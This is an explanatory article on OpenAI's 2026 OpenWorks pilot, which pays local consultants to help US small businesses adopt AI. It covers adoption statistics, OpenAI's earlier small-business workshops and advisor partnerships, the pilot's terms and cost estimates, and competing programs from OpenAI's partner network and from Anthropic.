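# OpenWorks, OpenAI's program of free AI consulting for small businesses

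## Small businesses and their use of AI in 2026

OpenWorks is a pilot program in which OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, pays local AI experts to work in person with independently owned small businesses in the United States, at no charge to the businesses. OpenAI announced the program on 23 November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Launches OpenWorks, Paying Local AI Experts Up to $8,000 a Month*). It calls the experts OpenWorks Partners. OpenAI's program page, *OpenWorks*, describes projects that the owner picks, such as an ad campaign or a tool that the staff can keep using without the expert's help.

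The U.S. Small Business Administration sets size limits industry by industry to decide which firms qualify for its loans. For statistics, its Office of Advocacy counts any independent business with fewer than 500 employees as small, so a plumber working alone and a factory with 400 staff both count. In 2025 it put the total above 36 million, and roughly four in five of these businesses have no employees. *ChatGPT Discusses How They are Powering a New Wave of Small Business*, a promotional interview from YourUpdateTV, gives the same total. OpenAI aims at the smaller of these businesses. Its training arm, OpenAI Academy, invited restaurants, shops, service providers and online sellers with roughly 1 to 100 employees to one online workshop.

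### What ChatGPT does for a shop or a restaurant

In its basic form, ChatGPT answers typed or spoken requests one at a time. ChatGPT Business is a paid workspace where a team shares company information and connects the apps the firm already uses. The owner controls who has access, and OpenAI says that by default it does not train its models on the firm's data. ChatGPT Work is an agent, meaning software that carries a job through several steps. OpenAI announced it in summer 2026 and suggested in *Introducing the ChatGPT for small business program* (2026) that an owner might have it review the inventory and propose new products. A dot is a personal agent that acts through the accounts its user connects and continues ongoing work without a new request each time.

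Even the plain chat can handle a detailed task such as updating menu prices. Ted Taylor, a former semiconductor executive who owns three Schlotzsky's restaurants in New Mexico, revises his prices every year and demonstrated the process at the OpenAI online event *How AI Expands What Small Businesses Can Do* (2026). He gave ChatGPT the restaurant's location and asked for new prices based on local competitors' prices and portion sizes. He set one target for the yearly increase in the restaurant and another for delivery orders, which carry a markup. He also said which items should rise more or less than the rest, asked ChatGPT to avoid price shocks, and pasted in a table of the menu with current prices. Within moments, ChatGPT listed each item's old price and recommended prices in store and for delivery, with reasons available for each change.

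Taylor still reviews such a list himself. The first attempt sometimes lacks context, he said, so he either corrects a price by hand or adds the missing fact and runs the request again. He estimated that a comparison like this would take him days without AI. OpenAI had chosen the speaker, and the demonstration ended at the price list, so it didn't show whether diners accepted the new prices.

At the same event, Larissa Guetter showed how an agent now does checks that used to take her hours. She and her husband run the ATV Big Air Tour by themselves, a motorsports show with 26 events this year. She set up a morning briefing in ChatGPT Work that runs on a schedule. The agent looks up how venues, local media and others have listed the next show and sends her links to the mistakes. One client had advertised the wrong date, and another listing gave the start time as 8 p.m. instead of 7. There is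 even less public evidence about dots, and most of it is testimonials. James Costello, a demolition contractor quoted on OpenAI's small-business page, credits his dot with freeing him from pricing jobs all day.

### How many small firms use AI

The best national measure of AI use is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts every two weeks with a nationally representative sample of businesses. The Bureau asks whether each business used AI in any business function during the past two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks like drafting emails, so older figures are lower and not comparable with newer ones.

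According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI at any point from December 2025 to early May 2026. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and 32% among those with 100 to 249, but below 20% among firms with four or fewer. The gap was widening, since use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. About 14% of retailers used AI, compared with 39.7% of firms in the information sector. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*, which charts the same survey up to 9 August 2026, shows roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest using AI.

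Most firms that use AI use it in only a few business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper based on extra questions in the same survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those firms, 57% used it in three or fewer functions.

Other surveys have found far higher rates of AI use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026) reports that 66% of small businesses use AI, up from 23% in 2023. In March, Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) put the figure at 76%. By October, the bank was reporting 86%, this time from a survey of 2,474 owners who had taken part in its own training program, 10,000 Small Businesses, according to Scribner's *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (2026).

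Part of the gap with the Census figure must come from who answers the surveys. Owners who sought out a business course are likely to be more ambitious than average, and their businesses may be larger. The wording of the questions also matters. An owner who used ChatGPT a few times in the spring could truthfully tell one pollster that the business uses AI and tell the Census Bureau that it does not, because the Bureau asks about the past two weeks. A fifth is the safer figure for American small firms in general. The higher figures describe better-connected owners, who may also be the first to hear about a program like OpenWorks.

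### Four million users

*Main Street Entrepreneurship, Powered by ChatGPT*, a May 2026 OpenAI report by Kevin Wadman, estimated that at least 4 million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business. The figure counts people rather than firms. Wadman took a random sample of more than 300,000 US users on consumer plans and used an automated classifier to analyze their messages from that month. Users were counted only if a message linked them to their own business or showed them exploring a specific business idea. Wadman calls the figure a lower bound because it excludes vague mentions, freelancing and casual side work.

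This number and the Census percentages can't be used to check each other. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) reports that 71% of these users already ran a business and 29% were still planning one. That makes about 2.8 million active owners, or roughly 8% of 36 million small businesses, but the 8% is a poor estimate of the share that use AI. It counts two partners in one bakery twice, and it omits owners who use another company's AI and anything done inside a ChatGPT Business workspace. The Census survey covers only businesses with employees, so it leaves out people working alone, who make up most of the 36 million and probably many of Wadman's users.

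Retail and e-commerce accounted for 21% of the active owners in Wadman's count, nearly the largest group, while the Census Bureau found retailers less likely than average to use AI. Both can be true because the first figure is retail's share of users, the second concerns the share of retailers that use AI, and the country has many retailers.

Workers' use of AI also appears to exceed what firms report. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows the share of workers using generative AI at work rising from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025. Around the end of that period, firms that reported using AI employed only 32% of the workforce. That share counts everyone at those firms, including people who don't use AI, so it should be at least 41% if every firm knew of and reported its employees' use. Differences between the surveys may explain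 some of the gap, but a fair number of people appear to use AI at work without their employer counting it. In a small firm, this might be one bookkeeper with a private account.

Owners use ChatGPT mostly for office work. Marketing and copywriting made up 26% of use among Wadman's active owners, followed by customer communication at 11% and legal and compliance questions at 10%. In Scribner's figures from the Goldman program, 66% of owners used AI for productivity tasks such as notes and emails, 64% for written marketing content and only 15% for writing or fixing software. People already running a business made up 67% of the entrepreneurial users on ChatGPT's free plan and 81% on Pro, the most expensive consumer plan. OpenAI interprets this as demand deepening once a business is operating, but the reason may just be that people with revenue can afford a subscription.

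### Doing other people's jobs

People in very small firms often do work outside their own occupation, such as marketing, and OpenAI economists Caroline Chin and Alex Martin Richmond looked for evidence of this in what people ask ChatGPT. *Work at the Frontier* (2026) covers more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users who had stated their role when signing up for ChatGPT Business. A model matched each message to an activity in O*NET, the Labor Department's database of the work each occupation involves. Generic work such as email accounted for 61.5% of messages, work from the user's own occupation for 21.8%, and work from another occupation for 16.8%, as when a salesperson asks for help with a faulty application.

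This last share was higher in small workspaces, at 18.9% in those with two to five seats (paid places for users) and 16.3% in those with 101 or more. Richmond's explanation at the OpenAI event was that people with only two or three colleagues have few others to turn to, so they try the AI.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. The steady decline with size appears only among users in the middle half by message volume, and not among the heaviest users. The number of seats is also a poor measure of company size, because a company with 500 employees that buys four seats is counted in the smallest group. TechInformed, a technology news site, concluded that the results cannot establish that small-business employees cross occupational lines more often than others. Chin and Richmond call their comparisons descriptive, and they did not observe whether anyone used the output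 or whether it was any good.

OpenAI followed this up on 16 September 2026 with *How workers are unlocking new ways of working*, which examines whether such borrowed tasks become habits. The sample is again ChatGPT Business users in general, not small firms in particular. Cailian Press (财联社, 2026) gives the main figures in *OpenAI最新研究* ("OpenAI's latest research"). Among about 6,200 workers followed from April to July, tasks from outside their role that they had tried before grew from 13.1% of their AI activity to 25.9%. Some of that growth may simply reflect the passage of time, since more tasks count as tried before the longer a person is observed. More tellingly, workers who had used AI for a given outside task in one month had a 23.6% chance of using it for that task the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who had not. Colleagues had much less influence. When someone in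 their workplace already did such a task, 3.1% of workers took it up, compared with 2.5% when nobody did. If the same holds in small firms, helping an owner through a task once matters more than having a colleague who already does it.

### What holds owners back

In the Goldman program's survey, 73% of businesses spent $100 or less a month on AI, Scribner reported, and in the Washington, D.C., area about 12% paid nothing. Low spending may mean that owners cannot afford more or that cheap plans meet their needs. Six in ten small businesses also told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that they fear differing state laws on privacy and AI will raise their litigation and compliance costs.

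A lack of skill seems to be the larger problem. Of the businesses in Goldman Sachs' March survey, 76% used AI but only 14% had worked it fully into their core operations. One owner said in the bank's announcement that "many of us are still figuring out how to use it effectively". In the Chamber's survey, 95% of AI-using firms said they were working to improve their employees' skills, and 47% offered training on the job.

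OpenAI has made the clearest statements that small businesses lack time for AI and don't know where to begin, though it has training to offer and gives no percentages. In *Helping 1,000 small businesses build with AI*, the company wrote that many small firms lack the time, resources or technical background to explore AI. On 30 September 2026, in *Helping small businesses put AI to work*, a post accompanying a report on small teams, it added that figuring out where to start also takes time.

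Trust in AI is harder to survey, because owners may not know when they shouldn't trust it. Richmond raised this problem at the OpenAI event, using herself as an example. She can now make a website with AI, but she has never launched one professionally and would not know how to judge it, or whether a blind visitor could use it. She advised owners to decide which jobs they can properly hand over to AI and to set up basic procedures for reviewing its work, above all in regulated fields such as law.

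## OpenAI's earlier training for small businesses, November 2025 to October 2026

OpenAI began with the Small Business AI Jam, a single day of workshops held on 20 November 2025 in Detroit, Houston, Miami, New York and San Francisco. It ran the event with the delivery company DoorDash and SCORE, a nonprofit whose volunteers mentor business owners. Entry was free for owner-run businesses with up to 100 employees. OpenAI had announced that more than 1,000 owners would take part and that each would leave with at least one tool ready to use.

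OpenAI's after-action report, *OpenAI's 2025 Small Business Jam* (2025), counted 530 owners at the event, about half the figure of 1,000. That figure fits the number of registrations. *FIU helps power OpenAI Academy's effort to bring AI skills*, an article from FIU Business at the Florida university that helped run the Miami event, reports that more than 1,000 businesses signed up, over 200 of them in Miami. Some registrants probably didn't turn up, as often happens with free events. Others may never have had a seat, since OpenAI Academy told applicants that registering didn't guarantee one.

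### A day at the Jam

According to the timetable in OpenAI Academy's *Small Business AI Jam 2025* (2025), mentors first spent 90 minutes introducing ChatGPT. Owners then had an hour before lunch to design a tool for their business and 90 minutes after lunch to build it. The day ended at 3 p.m. with half an hour of demonstrations. Beginners could watch introductory videos beforehand, and everyone received a pack of ready-made prompts. OpenAI sent 134 staff volunteers, about one for every four owners.

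Mike Manidis, who owns a skateboard shop in San Francisco, had never used AI in the business before he came to the Jam. He estimated that he had been spending about 10 hours a week creating product listings in Shopify, the software that runs his till, because every new item needs its own sizes, colors and description. At the Jam he worked out a routine in which he uploads a supplier's catalog and ChatGPT finds the matching descriptions and lays them out for him to copy and paste. OpenAI doesn't say how long the listings took him afterwards.

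Jessica Dolcy, who runs a consulting firm in New York, already considered herself a power user. Her work requires reading requests for proposals, the documents in which governments and other organizations invite bids. Some are 50 pages long. With the volunteers' help, she built a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own saved instructions, that reads each request and goes through a checklist to help her decide whether to bid. She said it saves her 30 to 45 minutes per document. Vaneese Johnson, who runs a careers consultancy alone, built a process that turns phone photos of business cards into a list of people to contact.

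Leona Milton, who runs a restaurant in Detroit with five other people, wanted help with inventory. OpenAI wrote in the report that her new setup eliminated the need to count stock by hand every day, which seems too strong. ChatGPT can estimate from sales and deliveries what should be in the fridge, but the estimate won't account for spoiled or missing food until somebody checks.

### The 78% and the 42%

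In OpenAI's survey of participants after the Jam, 85% called it very or extremely valuable, 96% said they would recommend it, and 92% said they would definitely apply what they had learned in the next 30 days. Seventy-eight percent said they had left with a functional workflow, roughly a set of steps using AI that they could reuse.

The report came out by 15 December, so the owners answered within four weeks of the event. Its text omits the exact survey date, how many of the 530 responded, and any mention of a comparison group. If satisfied owners were more likely to respond, all four figures are too high.

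The 78% is the most useful of these figures because it concerns something the owners had just made, rather than how they felt or what they intended to do. About a fifth of those who answered did not get the working tool OpenAI had promised everyone. But the owners judged for themselves what counted as functional, and OpenAI has not reported checking which workflows were still in use a few months later.

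When OpenAI announced its next US program in July 2026, it repeated the 78% figure and wrote that at the Jams, "42% saved more than five hours a week with the help of AI". The 42% probably isn't a result of the training. According to a chart heading in the after-action report, most participants report regular time savings from AI and nearly three-quarters use it weekly, which describes their use of AI in general. Several of the owners in the report had already been using ChatGPT before the event. An owner who was already saving six hours a week could be counted in the 42% without having learned anything at the Jam.

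To find out what the Jam itself saved, OpenAI would have needed to follow similar owners who did not attend, ideally in a randomized trial. The event had more than 1,000 registrations and 530 attendees, so the owners who registered but stayed home may have been a rough comparison group, though they differed from those who came.

OpenAI's staff also watched people work, and saw the strongest results when an owner started with a task that already came up every week. Connecting email, documents or spreadsheets helped more than any single prompt, and owners who knew their customers and numbers well spotted mistakes faster. These are impressions from one day, but they are more specific than the survey. OpenAI said that future events would provide more mentoring and continuing support from other owners.

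### Twenty thousand firms in Europe

Two months later, on 28 January, OpenAI's *The next chapter for AI in the EU* (2026) announced the SME AI Accelerator, a free program with the travel company Booking.com for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The program aimed to help 20,000 firms, nearly 40 times the Jam's attendance, in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Ireland and the UK. INSME's *BVMW partners with OpenAI and Booking.com to bring AI Training*, a notice about the German business association that joined the program, gives the deadline as the end of 2026. OpenAI cited Eurostat figures for 2025, according to which 17% of small businesses used AI, compared with 55% of large ones.

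OpenAI's *SME AI Accelerator* (2026) lists six one-day events for the in-person part, from Dublin on 25 March to Paris on 8 June. Firms had to apply for a place. The format was similar to the Jam's. In Paris, the morning had an hour of demonstrations and exercises, then 90 minutes of design work with mentors.

At the Jam's average of 106 owners per city, six days like these would train about 640 firms, or 3% of the 20,000 target. Nearly all the rest would have to learn online. OpenAI Academy's *SME AI Accelerator* describes a one-hour livestream on 21 May, led by an OpenAI account director. It covered the basics of prompting, and OpenAI Academy promised that each viewer would build a first workflow within the hour. A firm that watched this and a firm that spent a day with mentors in Munich may both count toward the 20,000, though the firm in Munich got much more help.

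OpenAI does not appear to have published how many firms it has trained so far, or any results for them. After the London event, its co-host, Enterprise Nation, reported in *How UK SMEs are using AI to transform operations* that British SMEs using AI save 5.2 hours a week. That figure comes from OpenAI's research on UK firms that use AI and does not measure what the participants gained.

Within a day of the program's announcement, Hospitality Today's *OpenAI's European AI charity is Booking.com's SME sales funnel* (2026) argued that the free workshops would supply Booking.com's business service with 20,000 likely customers. Booking.com has an obvious interest in meeting small firms. But the article appeared almost two months before the first event, so it can only be a judgment about motives, not evidence of what Booking.com later did with anyone's contact details.

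### Shorter workshops and a standing program

In the United States, OpenAI moved from one big day to a series of smaller events with local hosts. On 25 June 2026 it held a morning workshop at San Diego State University together with the California governor's economic development office, according to San Diego State University's *OpenAI Community Event*. On 21 July it announced the ChatGPT for small business program, which has four parts:

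- webinars that demonstrate the agent ChatGPT Work on jobs such as accounting and marketing
- in-person workshops across the country with the OpenAI Academy team
- written, video and interactive guides, some of which an owner can upload into ChatGPT Work to start a task
- plugins, ready-made skills and special offers from software companies including Shopify, Intuit, Dropbox and Wix

The announcement set no target for the number of firms. The plugins link ChatGPT to software a shop already runs, which addresses the problem OpenAI's staff had noticed at the Jam. A good Shopify plugin might end the copying and pasting for an owner like Manidis.

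The workshops were shorter than the Jam, which had 4 hours of instruction and practice. OpenAI Academy and SCORE organized one in Irving, Texas, on 24 August that had 2 hours and 45 minutes, with 90 minutes on the basics and 75 on more advanced prompting and workflows, according to OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT for small businesses* (2026). Participants received three free months of ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan for one person. A session with the Brooklyn Chamber of Commerce on 5 August was by invitation only and ran for three hours in the evening, which probably suits people who can't close their shop for a day.

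The content stayed fairly basic. The July announcement was mostly about ChatGPT Work, but the Irving outline lists ordinary chat features such as web search, data analysis and voice. TechInformed's *OpenAI adds hands-on AI support for small businesses* gives the same list for a workshop in Monterey County, California, on 23 July. This was a sensible place to start for owners who had hardly used ChatGPT, though someone like Dolcy would have known much of it already.

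### Training the advisors

In September 2026 OpenAI began to train other organizations' staff as teachers. Until then, owners had mostly learned from OpenAI's own people, which limits how many owners can be trained. At the Jam's ratio of one volunteer to four owners, 20,000 firms would take about 5,000 volunteer days. *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026), a news summary of an OpenAI post, describes the process. An organization such as a school or a small-business network nominates employees. They learn the Academy's curriculum and how to run a practical workshop, including how to help people apply AI to their own tasks and evaluate the results. They must pass an assessment of their teaching before they can lead a session.

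A week later, on 30 September, America's SBDC (2026) announced that it would work with OpenAI to bring AI training to small businesses nationwide. America's SBDC is the association of the country's Small Business Development Centers (SBDCs), nearly 1,000 local offices that advise business owners for free. Universities, colleges and state agencies host most of them, and Congress partly funds them. In its own announcement, OpenAI argued that a trusted advisor can make it easier to start using AI.

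OpenAI Academy will train about 150 SBDC advisors through the Community Trainer Program, according to *America's SBDC and OpenAI Bet on Local Advisors* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post that draws on both organizations' statements. Each participating network will then hold at least one in-person workshop, and together they are to reach at least 1,000 businesses. Owners should leave with a plan for using AI, and the advisors are expected to follow up with them. Advisors and owners who complete the workshops get ChatGPT Plus for free. The two organizations also plan to write guides for particular kinds of work, such as exporting and government contracting.

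The target is modest, at fewer than seven businesses per trained advisor, while the SBDC network serves about a million entrepreneurs a year by OpenAI's count. If the partnership has a large effect, it will come from advisors using their training in ordinary appointments with clients who never attend a workshop. Neither organization has set a target for those appointments.

The centers also had some experience with AI before OpenAI got involved. The University of North Dakota's *Google announces $10M grant to America's Small Business Development Centers* (2024) reports that Google's charitable arm gave the network $10 million for AI clinics in 2024. The association's own certification course has trained more than 500 advisors, according to Mchunu. This experience makes it easier to find 150 capable teachers, though it will also make it harder to tell what OpenAI's training added.

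One clear advantage of local advisors is that owners already know them. Three AI consultants from the SBDC at Florida International University attended the Miami Jam. Alden Chance, a sushi restaurant owner who spoke there, told the audience that he would not have come without the center, FIU Business reported. He is only one satisfied client, and the article comes from the university that hosts the center, but a busy owner would probably sooner accept an invitation from an advisor than from a software company.

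No results from the partnership have appeared yet. The organizations planned to phase it in over the months after the announcement and did not publish a full schedule by state, so it would be early to expect results.

### What remains after the workshop

Follow-up by advisors is the biggest change from the Jam, which offered continued help through an online community, further virtual sessions and office hours. A few hours at an event are enough to make a first version of something, but someone still has to connect it to the business's accounts, test it on difficult cases, show the staff how to use it and notice when it goes wrong. Most of this is easier to do at the business, where the files and employees are. People also drop new habits quickly, as most workers did with borrowed tasks in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT Business users.

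An SBDC advisor can help with some of this, but has many clients and much else to discuss with them, such as loans. Advisors may also not see building a tool for a client as their job. Under OpenWorks, which OpenAI announced less than eight weeks after the SBDC partnership, OpenAI pays local partners to do that work alongside the owner.

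## The OpenWorks launch of 23 November 2026 and its terms

OpenAI announced OpenWorks in a post on X on Monday, 23 November 2026. The program page has separate sign-up forms for people who want to become OpenWorks Partners and for businesses that want help. OpenAI says its goal is a nationwide network of partners who work in the areas where they live. It offers to help businesses save time, save money and grow.

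Most of the detailed terms come from a short news article that Faisal published the next day on the technology site Paktechstan. It covers the eligibility rules, the partners' duties and the pilot communities. The article makes at least one small error, placing the SBDC partnership in October when OpenAI had announced it in September. Its details are probably mostly right, but they are a reporter's account and could differ from the contract a partner signs.

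### Which businesses can get help

According to Faisal, OpenAI wants to help independently owned American businesses such as restaurants, retailers, service firms and manufacturers, and their owners need no technical experience. Companies can't take part if they sell software (including by subscription), are backed by venture capital or are owned by private equity.

The ownership rules can treat businesses differently even when they look identical to customers. Private equity firms have bought many dental practices, veterinary clinics and plumbing companies in recent years. A plumbing company owned by such a firm couldn't get a partner's help, while a family-owned competitor could. This makes some sense if OpenAI wants to help businesses that have nowhere else to get it, since an investor with dozens of companies can hire its own consultants. The software rule probably has a similar purpose,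 though it also excludes a programmer who sells one small app and has no money for marketing.

It is less clear how franchises would be classified. Ted Taylor, who showed how ChatGPT could revise menu prices, owns three restaurants that carry a national chain's name, so he might count as an independent owner or as part of the chain. Faisal also doesn't mention a limit on the number of employees, whereas OpenAI's Small Business AI Jam in 2025 admitted only businesses with up to 100.

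A business that gets a place receives one-on-one guidance, practice with tools it already uses, and three free months of ChatGPT Business, the paid workspace for teams. The main difference from the workshops, where everybody followed the same timetable, is that the owner chooses the project. The task an owner finds most annoying may not be the one where AI can help most, so a good partner would sometimes have to persuade the owner to choose a different project.

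### What a partner does and earns

Faisal reports that partners commit to four full days of free, in-person work with local businesses each month and to one community workshop. Williams (2026), in *Earning 7 thousand euros a month to teach artificial intelligence*, gives nearly the same terms but calls the four days a minimum, although the article's headline uses the word "enough". The difference matters to applicants because a partner who regularly works six days for the same stipend earns much less per day. The two articles appeared on the same day and may both rest on OpenAI's announcement, so their agreement on four days is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be.

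In return, OpenAI pays a stipend of up to $8,000 a month and supplies tools, resources and support for the workshops. Twelve full payments would total $96,000, but according to Faisal, OpenAI has stressed that the role is not a full-time job with a guaranteed $96,000.

Five days is about a quarter of the working days in a month, so the role would suit a freelancer or a small consultancy with other clients. Someone with an ordinary full-time job would find it difficult, since the work has to happen in person and mostly while the businesses are open.

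On the application form, candidates describe a real problem they have solved with AI, what changed as a result, and which businesses they would help first. The first two questions favor people who have made something work over people with certificates, which seems right for this job. The last favors people who already know local owners. That should get the visits started quickly, since these partners won't have to wait for strangers to fill in OpenAI's other form.

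It could also distort the results, because a partner will think first of owners who are friendly, organized and curious about AI, and those owners might have done well without help. If partners fill most of their days this way, the program will look more effective than it would be for a typical restaurant or shop. OpenAI does not appear to have said how many places will go to businesses that apply through the form and how many to those that partners bring in.

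### The 20 pilot communities

Faisal names 20 communities but not their states. By region, they are:

- Midwest: Chicago, Cleveland, Fargo, Kansas City, Madison, South Bend and St. Louis
- South: Atlanta, Austin, Charleston, Charlotte, Houston, Jackson, Nashville and Oklahoma City
- West: Incline Village, Los Angeles, Olympia and Seattle
- Northeast: New York

Jackson is most likely the capital of Mississippi, but it could be the resort town in Wyoming. Charleston could be the city in South Carolina or the one in West Virginia.

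The communities vary widely in size. New York has more than 8 million people, while Incline Village, on the Nevada shore of Lake Tahoe, has around 9,000. One partner working four days a month could get to know a fair share of the shops in Incline Village within a year or two, but would hardly be noticed in New York. OpenAI will therefore learn more from the small communities about whether a partner can change how a whole town's businesses use AI.

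Of the five cities that hosted the Jam, only Houston and New York are on the list. Detroit, Miami and San Francisco are missing, although OpenAI already had hosts and several hundred past participants across the five cities. People elsewhere can apply to bring the program to their hometowns, and OpenAI says it will add communities as recruitment continues.

None of the 20 communities is publicly known to have a partner yet. Faisal wrote that the pilot "is running" in these places, but OpenAI says on the program page that it is still recruiting its first partners. It does not appear to have named any selected partners or added any communities to the list in the first two weeks.

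OpenAI may have tried the idea on a small scale before the launch. The program page has photographs of a shopkeeper at a business called Tiny Things and of equipment at another called Sign Badgers, and the description of its preview image mentions "local businesses and partners". The photographs don't show what either business needed or whether anyone built a tool that met that need.

### How much help the money buys

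A partner who receives the full $8,000, works four days with businesses and spends a fifth day on the workshop would earn $1,600 a day, or $200 an hour for an eight-hour day. But partners will also need time to prepare for visits and answer owners' questions afterwards. If this takes another four days a month, the rate falls to about $890 a day, or about $440 if OpenAI also pays only half the maximum.

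For the whole pilot, assume one partner in each of the 20 communities. The stipends would cost OpenAI at most $160,000 a month and pay for 80 business-days, meaning full days that a partner spends with a single business. Over a year this comes to $1.92 million and 960 business-days. How many businesses that can serve depends on how long each one needs:

| Days per business | Businesses served in a year | Stipend cost per business |
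|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | $2,000 |
| 3 | 320 | $6,000 |
| 6 | 160 | $12,000 |

The cost per business includes the partner's workshops but not the free ChatGPT Business accounts or the OpenAI staff who run the program. OpenAI could recruit several partners in a large city, which would raise the total cost and the number of businesses in proportion.

Three days seems a reasonable guess for how long a modest tool would take. At a shop like Mike Manidis's in San Francisco, where product listings took about 10 hours a week, a partner could spend the first day watching the owner create some listings and setting up a routine that drafts them from suppliers' catalogs. The second day might go to testing the routine on awkward products and correcting the mistakes. On the third, perhaps a month later, the partner could train the staff and fix whatever had stopped working.

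If the routine then saved half of the 10 hours, the shop would gain about 250 hours in a 50-week year, and OpenAI would have paid $24 for each hour saved. If the staff stopped using it after 12 weeks, they would save only 60 hours, at a cost to OpenAI of $100 each. All of these numbers except Manidis's 10 hours are invented, but the cost per hour saved depends heavily on whether the business keeps using the tool. A return visit in the third month may therefore help more than an extra day at the start.

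Few small firms would buy this help at its full cost. Many owners spend $100 or less a month on AI, so $6,000 equals at least five years of that spending.

OpenWorks gives each business much more attention than the Jam did, but reaches fewer businesses. The Jam's volunteers gave each owner about one hour of help, while a single full-day visit from an OpenWorks partner provides eight. The Jam reached 530 owners in one day. At three days per business, 20 partners would need about 20 months to help as many.

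The monthly workshops could make up some of the difference in numbers. If 20 owners came to each, the workshops in the 20 communities would reach 400 owners a month, compared with at most 80 through full-day visits. Most people might then encounter OpenWorks as a short class like those OpenAI was already running. When OpenAI publishes a count of the businesses it has helped, readers will need to know whether it includes workshop guests.

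A national program would cost far more. About 7 million American small businesses have employees. To give just 1% of them one day of help a year, OpenAI would need roughly 1,500 partners and up to $144 million a year in stipends.

### What OpenAI has not said

Faisal reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how many partners it will recruit, how long the stipends will continue or whether every partner will get the full amount. The length of funding matters most to applicants, because few consultants would turn down paying clients to keep five days a month free if the stipend could end after a few months. It also matters to businesses, because a tool may need fixing after the consultant's stipend has ended.

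OpenAI does not appear to have published how it will choose among applicants, either. A few other terms would affect how far an owner can trust the advice:

- whether a partner may sell further work to a business after the free visits
- whether a partner may recommend another company's AI when it suits the job better
- who is responsible if a tool gives a customer a wrong price, or if a partner mishandles the business's data

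The partners' contracts may settle these points. The first is the most delicate, because a consultant who hopes for paid work later has a reason to build something only a consultant can maintain. Building such a tool would defeat OpenAI's stated aim of leaving staff with tools they can keep using on their own.

OpenAI's trademark application gives a rough idea of what the OPENWORKS name could cover later. The company filed it on the day of the launch, according to Nebula's *OpenAI filed the trademark “OPENWORKS”*, which copies the details from the US Patent and Trademark Office. The application lists volunteer programs and charitable business projects, which fit the pilot. It also lists advising on business strategy, designing and maintaining AI software, and integrating AI models with an organization's data and applications, none of which has to be free.

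Companies tend to draft these lists broadly, so this one is weak evidence of a plan to charge. According to the filing, OpenAI had not yet used the name in US commerce, which fits a program still looking for its first partners.

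## What OpenAI gains and how rivals court the same businesses

OpenWorks came late in a year when OpenAI put far more money into consulting for larger companies. A company that hardly uses its AI subscription will probably cancel it, so OpenAI has good reason to help customers set up the software. Its two ways of helping large customers do this don't suit a shop with five employees.

### Consulting for larger companies

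In May 2026, OpenAI launched a consulting division whose experts advise companies on using tools like ChatGPT in their daily operations, according to the short news item *OpenAI Launches Business Consulting Service to Help Companies Use AI* (2026).

OpenAI serves customers it doesn't advise itself through the OpenAI Partner Network, a group of outside firms that sell and install its products. The network opened in July and had about 2,500 members by mid-November, according to *OpenAI Partner Network Hits 2,500 Partners And 300K Badges* (Haranas, 2026) in the trade publication CRN. OpenAI has put $150 million into the network and plans to add more in 2027. OpenWorks Partners are not members of the network, despite the similar name.

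The network includes the consultancies McKinsey and Bain. Colleen Kapase, who runs it, said there was room for small firms too. But the examples in an earlier article, *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners* (Haranas, 2026), were AI companies with 100 to 150 people, 20 to 30 times as many as work in the shop. To rise through the network's three tiers, a firm must meet targets for sales, technical skill, joint selling with OpenAI and experience installing its products. The firm's staff also earn badges by completing training in subjects such as building agents. Eliza, a New York consultancy, has collected about 500 badges since the program began and signed about 50 clients this year.

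A firm like that has little reason to take on a small shop. Much of the work in a consulting project, such as agreeing a contract and learning how the client's systems fit together, takes a similar amount of time whether 5 or 500 people will use the result. A hypothetical $50,000 project would cost a company with 500 employees $100 per employee, but a shop with five would pay $10,000 per employee. The sales targets also give the firm a reason to prefer large clients, because one client with 500 users counts for as much as 100 shops with five each.

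OpenAI also subsidizes some of this work for larger customers. Kapase told Haranas that the network's money pays for trial projects and for work after a sale, to "offset the cost to get to usage". OpenWorks looks like the same idea applied to much smaller customers, though OpenAI has not described it that way. An even split of the $150 million would give each member of the network $60,000, less than the $96,000 an OpenWorks Partner would get from a full year of maximum stipends. But OpenWorks is much smaller overall, since a year of maximum stipends for 20 partners would total a little over 1% of the network's fund.

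### Anthropic's workshops and fellows

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, began courting small firms six months before the OpenWorks launch. Its *Introducing Claude for Small Business* describes a package with 15 ready-made workflows and connections to software such as QuickBooks for accounts, PayPal for payments and Canva for design. To plan a payroll, for example, Claude compares the cash in QuickBooks with the payments due from PayPal, forecasts the next 30 days, ranks what is overdue and prepares reminders for the owner to approve before they go out. The package costs nothing beyond a Claude subscription and what the business already pays for the other software, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants small businesses to use Claude* (2026).

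Anthropic can offer the same 15 workflows to another thousand shops at little extra cost, whereas OpenAI has to pay for more days of a partner's time to reach more shops. But the workflows only help businesses that keep their records in software they can connect to, such as QuickBooks. An owner with a paper ledger and an old till would gain more from somebody who comes to the shop and looks at how the work gets done.

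Anthropic meets owners in person, but in groups. From 14 May it held free half-day workshops in ten cities with the consultancy Tenex, and gave everyone who came a month of Claude Max, one of its more expensive plans. *What 1,000 small business owners taught us about AI* (Ochman, 2026), by the head of Anthropic's US small-business work, reports that more than 1,000 people attended and that 80% of those who registered ran companies with 5 to 50 employees, many of them in construction, manufacturing and the trades. OpenAI had hoped to attract about 1,000 people to its one-day Jam in 2025.

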